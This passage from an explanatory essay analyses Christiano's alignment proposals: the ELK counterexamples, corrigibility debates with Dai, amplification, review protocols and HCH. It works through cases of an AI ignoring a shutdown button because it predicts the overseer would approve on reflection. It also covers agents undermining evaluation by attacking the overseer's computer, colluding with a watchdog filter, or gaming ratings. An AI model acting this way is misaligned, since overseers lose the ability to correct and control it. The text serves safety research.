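More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them. They think extra sensors may fail against sufficiently sophisticated plans, and they consider it dangerous to run an AI that keeps searching for ways around its own sensors.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better training methods. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes to those that overcame all the counterexamples it had already published. It then described new counterexamples to the winning approaches.

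In one winning idea, a thief blocks the camera with a screen that shows a film of the untouched room. If the screen goes up slowly, the camera records it going up. If it goes up between two frames, nobody can see that anything happened. As the screen gets faster, the human simulator's answer suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator's answer stays "stolen". Developers could therefore penalize reporters whose answers jump when the situation has barely changed. But it is hard to measure how much the situation has changed. If the predictor stores information as sentences, adding the word "not" makes a tiny change to its internal state but a huge change to what that state means, so an honest reporter's answer would have to jump too.

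Another proposal, which didn't win, was to train the reporter on the judgments of more and more careful people, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter might instead learn to imitate someone only a little more careful than anyone in the training data, and some tampering would still fool that person. The same objection applies to an idealized overseer. If Arthur has to extrapolate from the real Hugh to a better one, it may arrive at a Hugh who still doesn't know what Arthur knows.

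These counterexamples show only that a method could fail. The Center wants methods that work even in the worst case, but ordinary training may often produce a direct translator. Christiano and colleagues had hoped to make significant progress by the end of 2022 toward either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. In its 2025 safety plan, Google DeepMind still expected supervision to become harder as AI surpasses its overseers. In a 2026 comment under *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes rejected as a dead end Christiano's research on how humans could supervise highly capable AI. His skepticism is about the methods, so Christiano's claim about how much the overseer needs to know could still be right even if nobody finds a way to give the overseer that knowledge.

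### Actions that reach into the distant future

Even an overseer who knows everything Arthur knows may have trouble rating some actions. Hugh can rate insulating a pipe without a view on the distant future, because the effects mostly stay in the factory. But if Arthur proposes to build a more capable successor, the worth of that action depends on everything the successor goes on to do.

Christiano can't set such actions aside, because his 2014 plan relies on them. Arthur might help Hugh define a better overseer, or act as the overseer of its own successor. Christiano expected this process to lead to the right place as long as the early overseers approve of moving to more powerful ones and can recognize improvements.

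The bridge calculation shows how much Hugh has to know about the future to rate a successor. Let a good successor be worth 1, a disastrous one −L, and no successor 0. If Arthur estimates the chance of disaster at 1%, building is worthwhile only if

0.99 − 0.01L > 0

so L has to be below 99. Hugh can reject this successor without knowing L at all precisely, since losing control of the future is surely more than 99 times as bad as one good successor is useful. If the chance of disaster is one in a million, he has to say whether L is above or below 999,999. That question is about the value of the whole future, which is what rating actions was supposed to avoid. It's also harder if another developer will build something more dangerous in the meantime, because turning the successor down is then no longer worth 0. Hugh has to compare two risky futures.

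He might do better to ask whether the successor will still let people correct it. That question is closer to asking whether the diamond is in the vault, and Arthur may well know the answer. Christiano and colleagues take a similar approach. They admit that asking an AI how good an action's consequences are goes far beyond the questions they hope to get answered. For example, to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally, people might need concepts that nobody has yet. Christiano and colleagues would leave such judgments to better-informed people in the future.

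This makes it important that those people are still the ones Hugh would trust. Christiano and colleagues imagine a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips and designs a ten-second advertisement. Five years after watching it, a person decides to devote their life to making paperclips, and nothing in between looks suspicious. An overseer who checks whether the person is safe, fed and free will find nothing wrong. They suggest comparing this person with versions who watched other, equally harmless-looking advertisements. If almost all of the others think the paperclips are a bad idea, Hugh has a reason to avoid the advertisement, even if he never learns how it works. They consider this plausible but far from worked out, partly because the AI would have to answer questions about many things that didn't happen. The method can also go wrong if most of the alternatives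 are harmful. For example, if the comparison were between people breathing different mixtures of air, and most of the mixtures slowly drove people mad, those who stayed sane would look suspicious.

### Predicting the overseer's own reflection

The derivation treats u as fixed, as if the worth of an outcome were a fact like the position of the diamond. But for some plans, the outcome's worth may be only what Hugh would say it is after enough thought. A sufficiently capable Arthur might be able to predict that answer. The prediction would then be part of what Arthur knows, so by Christiano's standard Hugh would have to know it too.

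Suppose Hugh spends an afternoon considering a plan that would change what the factory's workers want from their lives, and rates it 6. Arthur predicts an 80% chance that Hugh would rate it −10 after a century of thought and a 20% chance that he would rate it 10, for an average of −6. If Hugh learns of this forecast and treats it as evidence about what is good, he will lower his rating, perhaps to −6. The predicted result of a century of thought then determines what Arthur does, although nobody did the thinking. If Hugh believes that a century of thought would only corrupt him, he can ignore the forecast and keep his rating at 6. Even if Hugh knew everything Arthur knows, he would still have to choose between these responses.

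How much reflection counts therefore depends on the agent. If Arthur can't predict Hugh beyond the end of the week, it adds nothing to what Hugh can work out at his desk, but if it could predict a thousand years of Hugh's reflection, it would bring back almost everything an idealized overseer would say. In 2014 Christiano called an overseer who can evaluate the entire future "impractical overkill" for near-term agents, because they don't have to think about the entire future. That reason gets weaker as agents improve.

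It may weaken slowly. Christiano and colleagues don't expect an AI to predict in any detail what people in the distant future will think, but they think it can manage with rough predictions, such as that people will be unhappy if they lose control of their future. Vague forecasts also have little effect on the ratings. If Arthur thought the century-long verdict equally likely to be −10 or 10, Hugh would learn only that he might be wrong.

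Hugh has one advantage over a designer who must define an idealized overseer in advance, because he can ask Arthur for forecasts under many conditions and decide afterward which to trust. But the forecasts may differ. If Arthur predicts a rating of −6 after a century alone with books and 4 after a century among friends, Hugh has to choose between them using only the judgment he has now.

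## Are short-term preferences still narrow if they are preferences on reflection?

Christiano describes approval-directed agents as working from a user's short-term preferences, which seems to leave little room for centuries of reflection. In September 2019, Wei Dai questioned what Christiano meant by "short-term". Their exchange is in the comments on Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), a post on whether people with safe AI could gain influence over the future as effectively as an unsafe AI.

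Dai saw a "fundamental tension" between respecting a user's short-term preferences and competing in the long run. Users make mistakes that an ideal strategist would avoid. An AI that goes along with those mistakes will do worse than one that understands the user's real goals and plans how to achieve them with superhuman skill.

Christiano answered that he meant something more like making the user money and keeping the user in control of it, or acquiring influence that the user could later use for any purpose. He didn't mean preferences like "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable."

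Dai pointed out that this was far broader than Christiano's earlier examples, such as wanting an appointment on Tuesday. Dai suspected that Christiano, probably unintentionally, read "short-term" narrowly when he argued that his design was safe and broadly when he argued that it was competitive. An agent that books appointments may well be safe, but it won't keep up with an AI that is taking over markets. Acquiring influence might let an agent keep up, but the safety of an agent that books appointments isn't evidence that this one is safe.

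### Preferences the user can't check

Christiano replied, in part, that Dai had confused two kinds of machine. Christiano never intended approval-directed agents or narrow value learners to exceed their overseers. They are candidates for one step of iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a training scheme in which a person with AI assistants makes judgments and a faster AI learns from those judgments. The AI that people eventually use learns from an even smarter AI, which knows as much as any unsafe competitor about which resources are worth having.

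This explains how a limited agent could contribute to a competitive system, but not whose preferences the finished system would serve. On that question, Christiano distinguished "preferences-as-elicited" from "preferences-on-reflection", which correspond to elicited approval and approval on reflection. He usually means preferences-on-reflection, the preferences a person would have after idealized reflection, though he acknowledged that nobody has a real definition of them.

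His reason was that users often can't tell whether they are in control or well informed. Suppose Arthur negotiates a contract that lets a supplier switch off the factory's boilers, and Hugh signs it without noticing the clause. If asked, Hugh would say he was in control. An agent that served only his stated view would count his preference for control as satisfied. To protect Hugh's control, Arthur has to consider what Hugh would say if he understood the contract.

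Christiano's earlier writing supports both readings. *Corrigibility* (Christiano, 2017) opens with a list of things he wants AI systems to help him do, including staying informed about the AI's behavior and keeping effective control of resources. People can be wrong about both, so the list makes more sense if it refers to preferences on reflection. But the essay's discussion of approval-directed agents represents a person's preferences by their answers to the question "how happy would you be if I did a?", which sounds like elicited approval.

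### Six ways for a preference to be short

Issa Rice found the discussion confusing too, and listed six things that "short" and "long" might mean. The examples below are mostly invented, and the last column gives Christiano's reply.

| What varies | Short | Long | What Christiano means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Hugh wants warm pipes this week | Hugh wants the factory open in fifty years | Short |
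| Acts or goals | Arthur takes the next step Hugh values most | Arthur steers the whole future toward high output | Short |
| Amount of reflection | Hugh's opinion today | Hugh's opinion after long thought | Long |
| Depth of search | Arthur compares three obvious plans | Arthur finds a plan with surprising consequences | Neither, a separate question |
| Intended or actual wish | Arthur buys apples because it thinks Hugh wants them | Arthur buys the oranges Hugh really wants | Neither, a separate question |
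| Understanding or evaluation | Hugh sees for himself why a plan works | Hugh and his AI assistants can only score the plan | Neither |

Rice had guessed Christiano's answers and got the first three right. Christiano thought depth of search was about how good the AI is at optimizing, whatever it is optimizing for.

The apple example comes from *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018), which calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. An AI that buys apples by mistake still counts as aligned, because it was trying to get what the operator wanted. Philosophers call this the *de dicto* reading. On the *de re* reading, the AI would have to pursue what the operator in fact wants.

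The last row mattered to Dai because an AI that takes only actions a person can understand can't match a superhuman strategy. So Dai guessed that Christiano had evaluation in mind. Christiano replied that a person with AI help might be a reasonable way to capture preferences on reflection, but that he didn't define them that way.

Abram Demski objected to the first row. On reflection, people like the taste of candy and avoid it only because of its later effects, so an agent that served only their near-term preferences would give them candy. Demski added that stretching the near term to 100 years wouldn't help, because the agent would then ignore people's preferences about the years after that.

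Christiano said that he hadn't considered this reading. He uses "short-term preferences" to mean preferences about what happens soon, but people rank what happens soon partly by its consequences, including distant ones. If a bag of candy gives Hugh 3 points of pleasure today and takes away 5 points of health over the following decades, its value under his short-term preferences, in Christiano's sense, is −2, so Arthur leaves it on the shelf.

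This handles the candy case, but it means Hugh can no longer rate only what an action achieves this week, which was one way to keep approval narrow. Christiano's Hugh considers all of an action's consequences, so the short horizon hardly limits what Arthur has to know about Hugh.

A strict horizon would restrict Arthur but reduce performance. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) discusses "myopic" goals, which concern the state of the world at most one step ahead. Agents with such goals often accept correction, but they perform worse, and methods such as MONA recover only part of the lost performance. Even a strict horizon doesn't stop an agent from causing long-term effects. *Some subtypes of taskishness / corrigibility* (2026) describes an agent that cares only about today and can build one of two successors. One makes ten paperclips today and shuts down, and the other makes ten a day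 forever. The agent has no reason to prefer the one that shuts down.

### The next move in a chess game

*List of resolved confusions about IDA* (Dai, 2019) soon collected the points that now seemed clear. A commenter on the post used the chess program AlphaZero to explain short-term preferences on reflection. AlphaZero's long-term preference is to win. Its short-term preference is the move its neural network outputs before any search, and its short-term preference on reflection is the move it picks after searching through a huge number of possible continuations.

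With invented numbers, a position might look like this:

| Move | Chance of winning, first glance | Chance of winning, after deep search |
|---|---|---|
| Develop the knight | 60% | 50% |
| Sacrifice the queen | 20% | 80% |

Before the search, the program prefers to develop the knight, and afterward it prefers the sacrifice. Both preferences concern only the next move, so Christiano is right that a short-term preference can rest on a great deal of reflection. The commenter noted that there are intermediate degrees of reflection, depending on how long the program searches.

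The example also shows that "short-term" excludes little once there is enough reflection. With unlimited search, the program would rank each move by the true chance of winning after it, just as a program whose only goal was to win would. This strongly supports the version of collapse in which approval direction and ambitious value learning have the same target. Christiano nearly grants this, writing that the distinction between short and long isn't that important for an AI that estimates preferences on reflection perfectly, and matters mostly for the ways an AI can fall short of that.

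Dai used chess to make a different point. Christiano had argued that users who expect other agents' resources to turn out more useful than their own would think their AI could do better by doing what those agents are doing. Dai imagined playing against a superhuman AI. The player knows the opponent is getting better positions but can only respond by handing every decision to another AI that plays directly to win and ignores the player's own ideas about how to win.

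Christiano can reply that the player would prefer the winning move on reflection, meaning after a deep enough search. An agent that acts on this preference can compete. But it is then playing directly to win, as Dai said it would have to, and the player's own ideas about the next move no longer limit it.

The goal in chess is known, but Hugh may not know what he ultimately wants. Christiano thought that estimating a user's values and then optimizing them would be much worse than trying to get what the user wants. One natural way to try is to get into a good position to influence the world and ask the user later. An ambitious value learner could carry on without asking, so Arthur behaves differently from one as long as it keeps asking Hugh and lets his answers change what it does.

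### Pressing the button

The term "corrigibility" had an older meaning than Christiano's. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called an AI corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. As Dai understood it, the original purpose was to ensure that somebody could always shut the AI off by pressing a physical button.

Dai concluded that if Arthur predicts that a reflective Hugh would want it to keep running, Arthur will resist the real Hugh's attempt to turn it off, even if the prediction is wrong. Arthur would therefore not be corrigible in the original sense.

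Let shutting down be worth 0. Staying on is worth 1 if Hugh would approve on reflection and −20 if he wouldn't. If Arthur thinks he would approve with probability p, it ignores the button when

p − 20(1 − p) > 0

which means that p has to be above 20/21, or about 95%. At 97%, Arthur expects to gain 0.37 by staying on.

Christiano said that if a well-calibrated AI with enough understanding of people decides not to be corrigible, we should expect it to be right on average. In the example, Arthur would be right 97 times out of 100, and the gains would outweigh the losses. Rice was unconvinced. Reflection is meant to change people's minds, he argued, so the present Hugh will often be unhappy with what Arthur does for the Hugh who has reflected. Christiano replied that he would still prefer an AI that satisfied his actual preferences to any other kind.

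But people often press an off button because they suspect that a machine's judgment is faulty. If Arthur says 97% in cases where the true figure is 60%, staying on is worth

0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 20 = −7.4

on average. Hugh can't correct this by pressing the button again, because the faulty estimate determines whether the button works.

*Corrigibility* had described the situation differently, saying that the agent turns off because the overseer prefers it to, not because it has received new evidence. This is true if "prefers" refers to what Hugh wants now. If it refers to what he would want on reflection, pressing the button is only evidence that he would want Arthur to turn off, and Arthur may have stronger evidence that he wouldn't.

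Christiano could say that a reflective Hugh would want Arthur to obey the button as a general rule. In the example, always obeying is worth 0, while letting Arthur decide is worth 0.37 if its estimates are good and −7.4 if it is overconfident. Obeying is the better rule if the chance of overconfidence is above about 5%. For a new and powerful machine, Hugh would probably put the chance higher, and a sensible Arthur would predict this. This is a good reason to expect Arthur to shut down in most cases, but not a guarantee, because an overconfident Arthur might also underestimate its own chance of being overconfident.

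Christiano accepted that our preferences on reflection might favor an agent that isn't corrigible, but he wrote that, for robustness, "we may want to enforce corrigibility in all cases" anyway. *Corrigibility Transformation* later proposed a way to do something like this. Its method turns nearly any goal into a version that accepts changes through designated channels, without a loss in performance. To do this, it uses the agent's predictions of how much reward the agent would get if it could prevent updates without giving anything up.

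If a method like this worked on Arthur, Hugh could rely on the button whatever Arthur predicted about him. But his safety would come from the added mechanism rather than from the rule of acting on approval. Without that mechanism, when Arthur is confident enough about what Hugh would prefer on reflection, it treats the button much as an ambitious value learner would. The exchange therefore also supports the claim that the two kinds of agent behave similarly in such cases.

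*Some subtypes of taskishness / corrigibility* separates the two kinds of agent in a similar way. It calls an AI that shuts down only because it does whatever people want "more of a full alignment solution", which reproduces corrigibility to the extent that people want it. By contrast, a deeply corrigible agent might find that part of its code would lead it to create a diverse utopia full of thriving civilizations. It would then repair the code or shut itself down, because nobody asked for a utopia. Arthur might leave the code alone if it predicted that Hugh would be glad of the utopia on reflection.

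### What else Arthur would have to learn

In the exchange, Christiano still thought it important that even a crude model of people would predict that they want the off button to work. He hoped that the AI would be corrigible, do something better by the standards we would hold on reflection, or make a predictable mistake that a smart enough AI might avoid.

Dai replied that this requires more than learning that Hugh wants a corrigible agent. Arthur must also learn how Hugh would want to reflect, since it could understand his present wishes perfectly and still extrapolate them badly. If it misjudges Hugh's present state of mind, it may predict the reflections of somebody slightly different. Dai wasn't sure that anyone had stated these assumptions, let alone defended them. Christiano agreed that the AI still has to be trying to do the right thing, that nobody has a clear definition of "the right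 thing", and that this seems like the main way to fail.

These difficulties also arise in specifying an idealized overseer, so the exchange at least partly supports the view that short-term preferences on reflection run into the same problems. Christiano doesn't ask the designer to settle them all beforehand. He treats idealized reflection as a hypothesis about how to capture a person's "actual preferences", and he admits that it could fail, for example if the person became selfish on reflection and turned against their present values. He claims that some such process is the best anyone can hope for, because any better method could become part of it. He may be right, but this leaves the process unspecified.

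It is also unclear whose reflection counts. Dai asked whether the hypothetical person doing the reflecting is the user or an overseer judging what the user would want. According to *List of resolved confusions about IDA*, the AI would serve a mixture of preferences from the user, the developer and perhaps law enforcement or other government agencies. Dai therefore considered it very misleading to call the AI "corrigible to the user". If Hugh is only a customer, the reflective preferences of Arthur's developer may count for more than whether Hugh presses the button.

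### Does the charge of equivocation survive?

Christiano first said that he had never used "narrow" and "short-term" interchangeably. Dai then quoted Arbital's *Act based agents*, where Christiano had described proposals built on short-term preferences and then asked, "What is 'narrow' anyway?" Christiano admitted that he had used "narrow" there to mean short-term, and apologized for the confusion.

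Dai's list records that "short-term" and "narrow" now mean different things, and that Christiano usually uses "preferences" to mean people's actual preferences, not the ones they would state today. According to the list, serving someone's short-term preferences is also a way to achieve corrigibility, not the same thing as corrigibility. An agent can fail to be corrigible even if it correctly learns that its user currently wants it to be. "Act-based" now describes an AI that serves short-term preferences on reflection, though Dai remarked that this no longer seems particularly act-based.

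A commenter on the list found it odd to give the ideal the plain name "preferences" and the common failure a longer one. The complaint is fair, because someone who hears that an AI follows its user's preferences will probably think of what the user would say if asked, and will expect the off button to work.

Dai's accusation mostly fails as a complaint about wording, since Christiano explained what he meant and corrected the passage where he had said something else, but the problem with the argument remains. The case for safety relies partly on easy predictions, such as that Hugh doesn't want to be killed. Hugh would almost certainly say the same after a year's thought, so here it makes no difference which preferences Christiano means. But the case for competitiveness depends on plans like the new catalyst, where what Hugh wants now differs from what he would want on reflection. For those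 plans, being able to predict the first easily is no evidence that Arthur can predict the second.

Christiano said he would be surprised if any equivocation hid an important problem, because he thought the big problems in his proposal were elsewhere. The shutdown case suggests that he was too confident. Dai's objection would be much weaker if Hugh himself reflected, with AI assistants explaining the catalyst or the contract to him before Arthur acted. Hugh might still make mistakes, but Arthur would have less reason to overrule him based on a prediction of what he would think if he knew more.

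## How could AI assistants do the work of idealized reflection?

An amplified overseer is a real person who judges actions with the help of AI assistants. A developer can show an amplified Hugh a contract or a new catalyst, let him question his assistants for an afternoon, and train Arthur on his rating. The developer can't do this with an idealized Hugh who has thought for a thousand years, because that Hugh exists only as a definition.

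For this to work, the assistants must be capable enough to explain the catalyst and trustworthy enough for Hugh to believe them. That seems to assume the problem is already solved, because a capable and trustworthy AI is what the developer is trying to build.

### Each agent helps to judge the next

Christiano's way around this, which he called bootstrapping, is to start small. If Hugh thinks for a long time, he can oversee an agent slightly smarter than himself. That agent then helps him oversee a slightly smarter one, and so on until technology sets the limit. Write X<sub>n</sub> for the nth agent and V<sub>n</sub>(a) for the rating Hugh gives action a with the help of X<sub>n</sub>. The next agent, X<sub>n+1</sub>, chooses

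the action a that maximizes E[ V<sub>n</sub>(a) ]

This is the ordinary approval rule, except that the overseer improves each round, only because Hugh's assistants get better while Hugh himself stays the same.

*Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, a guest post summarizing Christiano's scheme, divides each round into two steps:

X<sub>n+1</sub> = Distill( Amplify( H, X<sub>n</sub> ) )

Amplification gives Hugh, written H, many copies of the current agent. If he is working as a personal assistant, one copy can schedule the client's meetings while another orders lunch and another balances the budget. Hugh combines the results and makes better decisions than he or one copy could alone. These decisions take a lot of time and resources, so distillation trains a new AI to reproduce or satisfy them quickly. AlphaZero improves in much the same way, by training its neural network to predict immediately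 the move that a long search would find. Unlike in chess, where the rules determine who won, the only standard here is Hugh's judgment.

For the rounds to work well, Hugh must be able to judge the first agent without help. In each round, Hugh and his assistants together must do better than one assistant, and their decisions must still serve what Hugh wants. Training must then pass both qualities on to the next agent without introducing new aims. The post adds that at least some people must be capable enough that, with unlimited time, memory and helpers, they could eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could.

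The improvement in each round can be small. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) say in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* that it would be enough for ten copies working together to do 10% better than one. If training then loses 5% of that ability, each round still multiplies the agents' ability by 1.1 × 0.95, or about 1.045, so it doubles in 16 rounds. If training loses more than about 9%, the agents get worse. Hugh would probably notice a loss of ability, but a loss of trustworthiness is more dangerous because he checks each new agent with the help of the last one.

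Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five puzzles. In one, an AI had to say where an item ends up after many repetitions of the same shuffle of 64 items. The overseer could look up the result of a single shuffle, and knew that 32 shuffles are the same as 16 followed by 16 more. The AI learned to predict two shuffles, then used this to learn four, then eight, and so on, though nobody gave it the correct answers for the longer sequences. It learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as an AI that trained on correct answers. But the overseer was a short program, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can divide up real problems this way.

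### A protocol for reviewing actions

In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, Christiano turned bootstrapping into a procedure that he said programmers could already code, though he expected it to perform poorly in most domains at first. The procedure uses two learning programs, A and B, and a human operator called Hugh.

1. A proposes an action. In 99% of cases, the system simply takes it and moves on.
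2. In the other 1%, the system asks B whether to challenge the action. If B doesn't, the system takes the action and B scores 0.
3. If B challenges the action, the system notifies Hugh.
4. Hugh calls on as many further approval-directed agents as he likes to look for faults in the proposal. They follow the same steps, except that all of their actions go to B.
5. Hugh gives A a score of 1 or −1 for the proposal, and gives B a score of 1 or −1 for the challenge.
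6. The system drops the proposal, and A makes a new one.

Both programs learn to act as if Hugh would score them, so A's unreviewed actions should be as good as its reviewed ones. Hugh has little to do. If A takes a million actions, and B sees 10,000 of them and challenges 2% of those, Hugh reviews 200.

Reviews can lead to further reviews, however, because Hugh's assistants are under review too. Suppose they take 20 actions during each review and B challenges 3% of them. Each review then causes 0.6 more on average, so each original review leads to a total of 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5 reviews, including itself. If B challenges 5% or more, the expected number of reviews is infinite. Hugh can have this much help only if his assistants rarely take actions that need to be challenged.

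B's scores also affect which faults Hugh hears about. If B thinks that Hugh will find a challenge appropriate with probability q, it expects to score

q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1

so it speaks up only when q is above one half. If Hugh rewards only the challenges that uncover a real fault, B will keep quiet about a 10% chance that the boilers fail. He should also reward challenges that raise a serious enough risk, even if the plan turns out to be safe.

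### Explicability, efficacy and soundness

Christiano's hopes for the protocol depend on three conditions. One is *explicability*, which means the AI is nearly as good at explaining why it wants to do something as at choosing what to do. The explanation can take longer than the choice, but it must be rigorous enough to distinguish correct actions from incorrect ones. Christiano's example of a failure is a drone that has learned to fly by trial and error. Training the drone on how well it flies seems much easier than getting it to explain why a particular motor action suited the situation. The missing explanation hardly matters for a drone, since people can watch it fly and score the result, but it does matter for a maintenance schedule whose results take years to appear.

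*Efficacy* means that Hugh, with help, can evaluate an explanation as if he were as smart as his assistants. Christiano needs more than the trivial sense in which a person with an AI is always as smart as the AI because he can repeat whatever it tells him. Hugh and his assistants have to learn to evaluate explanations without any outside signal of who was right. Efficacy would fail if, for example, one assistant defended the catalyst, another attacked it, and Hugh sided with the better writer.

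*Soundness* means that A can't learn to undermine the evaluation. It fails if merely reading about an action distorts Hugh's judgment, or if A's output attacks his computer and registers approval before B can object. Hugh will discover some of these attacks by running the procedure and can guard against them, but this doesn't help if the first successful attack is a catastrophe.

Christiano once recommended a "watchdog", a slightly less intelligent program that would filter what A and B produced before Hugh saw it. He dropped the idea because A and B might implicitly communicate with the filter, and its limits would then no longer guarantee anything. He said this might be a bad sign of more surprises to come. The main remaining protection is that Hugh will already have dealt with many slightly weaker agents and can consult others as powerful as A. Christiano was unsure how well this would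 work once the agents were much more intelligent than their users.

### A tree of Hughs

If bootstrapping worked perfectly and never stopped, each assistant would answer the way Hugh would if he had the same kind of assistants. Christiano called this ideal HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), he imagines Hugh has a machine that answers any question by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh is consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano considered this the best precise description he knew of "a human's enlightened judgment", despite its many problems.

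A commenter asked how such a machine could produce an answer. If Hugh always passes his question on, so does every copy, and nobody answers it. Another commenter replied that each copy should answer the questions he can and split the rest into easier ones. To prove a theorem, Hugh might ask for three smaller results that together imply it. The copy who gets the first of these might ask for three more, and so on until a copy gets one he can prove directly.

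A real version has to stop somewhere. Suppose each person can ask five questions and the tree has four levels below Hugh. It then contains

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781

people. If each thinks for an hour, they do 781 hours of work, or almost twenty 40-hour weeks. Hugh could have his answer in about five hours, provided that everyone asks their five questions at once. With ten levels below him, the total would be about 12 million hours, the equivalent of nearly 1,400 years of thought without sleep. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes a similar limit, in which a worker has 15 minutes for each short task and a program may call on the worker at most n times. The 781 hours would pay for 3,124 of these calls.

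Christiano and colleagues show how people might break down the choice between two designs for a city's transit system. Hugh would ask which design is more useful, which costs more, and what could go wrong with each. The copy who gets the cost question would ask separately about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, and the copy who gets the construction question would look for comparable projects.

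The same method could catch the fault in the factory's new maintenance schedule. Hugh rates the schedule 8 because of its savings, but its true value is −20. This table shows one path down the tree, with invented figures.

| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh | How good is the new schedule? | It saves 8 but causes a loss of 28, so −20 |
| 1 | What damage could it do? | The boiler pipes burst in four years and the factory fails, a loss of 28 |
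| 2 | What happens if nobody flushes the boiler pipes? | They burst in four years |
| 3 | How long can the pipe walls corrode before they burst? | They can lose 2 mm, at 0.5 mm a year, so four years |
| 4 | How fast does this steel corrode in dirty water? | 0.5 mm a year |

The answers move up the table from the bottom. The copy at level 4 only looks up a number and doesn't need to know about the factory. The copy at level 3 does a division, and Hugh does a subtraction. The other 776 copies work on questions such as how large the savings are and what other factories have tried. The tree finds the corrosion only if somebody thinks to ask about flushing, so Christiano and colleagues include a search for risks among their first questions.

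Some of the answers are value judgments. To put the loss at 28, the copy at level 1 has to weigh repair bills against lost wages and danger to the workers. Christiano and colleagues hope that an AI can learn such judgments from how people combine the answers, while also learning to make good decisions. How people split the questions matters too. If Hugh asked "What do I value?" and then "Which plan is best by those values?", the tree would be attempting ambitious value learning, and any mistake in the first answer would carry over to the second.

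The tree also reduces the harm from drift. At the rate assumed earlier, 1 in 1,000 a day, Hugh's priorities have about a 3.2% chance of changing if he thinks alone for 781 hours. If 781 copies think for an hour each, the chance that at least one copy's priorities change is the same. But four in five of the copies are at the bottom of the tree, where they look up things like corrosion rates, and the priorities of the Hugh who gives the final rating have only a 1 in 24,000 chance of changing.

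Nobody knows how much a tree like this could figure out. A commenter asked Christiano about a tree with ten levels, in which each person has a day and can ask ten questions. That tree contains about 1.1 billion people. Christiano guessed that they could get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if they could also pass each other references to longer documents, but he said most people were less optimistic. The commenter doubted this because a day isn't long enough to become fluent even in calculus.

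Distillation removes the need for 781 copies of Hugh. The first agent, X<sub>1</sub>, learns to answer as Hugh would alone. Hugh then answers questions with the help of five copies of X<sub>1</sub>, and X<sub>2</sub> learns from those answers, so it stands in for six people. X<sub>3</sub> stands in for 31, X<sub>4</sub> for 156 and X<sub>5</sub> for all 781. Each training example takes Hugh an hour, however large the tree it represents.

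Even this could take too much of Hugh's time. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to predict how the overseer splits questions and combines answers, and used it to produce most of the examples. Training on their puzzles took between 6,000 and 24,000 contributions from the overseer, compared with tens of millions of examples for an AI trained on correct answers. At an hour each, 6,000 contributions would take Hugh about three years of full-time work, and they expect realistic tasks to need many more.

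### Imitating Hugh or winning his approval

Distillation can train an agent to give the answer that the amplified Hugh would give, or to give one that he would rate highly. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, explains that these methods lead to different trees. With unlimited data and training, a perfect imitator becomes HCH, a tree that contains only people. An approval-seeking agent leads to a tree in which people alternate with AIs. Each AI gives the answer that a person would rate most highly after consulting an older AI trained the same way. Hubinger thinks it would be hard to guarantee that such a tree is safe, since any of the AIs might be gaming the ratings.

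In the factory, an imitator suggests the new catalyst only if Hugh and his assistants would have thought of it themselves. An agent that seeks approval can suggest it as long as they would recognize it as a good idea, which is often easier than thinking of it. But the agent can also suggest a bad plan that sounds convincing. Hubinger points out that people would soon notice if such plans failed quickly. If the failures took years, as with the corrosion, the method would look better than it was.

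Imitation has a different weakness, because the agent must be able to do what it copies. A weak chess player who copies a grandmaster's queen sacrifice but can't copy the moves that follow loses the queen for nothing. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests that approval suits weak agents, which are unlikely to fool the user, and that imitation suits very powerful ones, which can reproduce what a person does. A real system may be strong in some ways and weak in others, so it might be able to manipulate Hugh but not imitate him.

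Christiano's compromise is to have Hugh do the task in a way that is easy to copy. Another AI, Eva, looks at one piece of work from Hugh and one from Arthur and guesses which is which. Each tries to pass for the other, but Hugh must do so without failing at the task. If they succeed, Arthur has learned to do the task in a way that a person would choose. This works only if there is some way of doing the task that both can use, which there wouldn't be if the task were to move and Hugh could only walk while Arthur could only crawl. Bootstrapping would still have to make up for whatever they can't both do.

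A developer could also use ratings to make the agent imitate Hugh. Hubinger notes that if Hugh rates an answer by how close it is to what he would have said before seeing it, the result is HCH again. The agent then loses the advantage of suggesting things Hugh wouldn't have thought of.

So a safety argument that relies on a tree made up only of people doesn't apply to an approval-directed agent, but Turner's objection to searching for high ratings does. The developer may not be able to avoid that objection by training the AI to imitate instead. Christiano and colleagues trained their system to imitate, but suspected that many important applications would need an AI that maximizes a reward learned from the amplified overseer.

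### Judging a plan without understanding it

The tree suggests how Hugh might approve of actions that he can't understand. Dai thought an AI would have to take such actions to be competitive. To understand the maintenance schedule, Hugh would have to see for himself how a skipped flush leads to a ruined factory, but to evaluate it he needs only an accurate rating, which he can work out from five answers without knowing anything about steel. Each step of the plan makes sense to at least one of the 781 copies, but possibly none of them understands the whole plan.

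After distillation, there may be no such steps. Christiano and colleagues expect the trained agent to discard the tree and solve the problem in its own way, perhaps with rules of thumb that treat the problem as a whole. They want it to have this freedom because solving the pieces of a problem separately can be very inefficient. But when X<sub>5</sub> tells Hugh that the pipes will last four years, it may not have reached this number by reasoning a person would recognize. He can ask for its reasons, but he then has to get the agent to report what it knows, which is the problem in the example of the vault and the diamond.

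Hugh's team must also be able to follow the agent's reasoning, at least in pieces. *Towards formalizing universality* asks whether some kinds of reasoning work but are fundamentally beyond human understanding. If so, an agent that uses them will know things that no number of Hughs could check. Byrnes doubts that amplification would get far enough for this to matter, because he expects the resulting AIs to be too weak to play an important role in causing or preventing a catastrophe.

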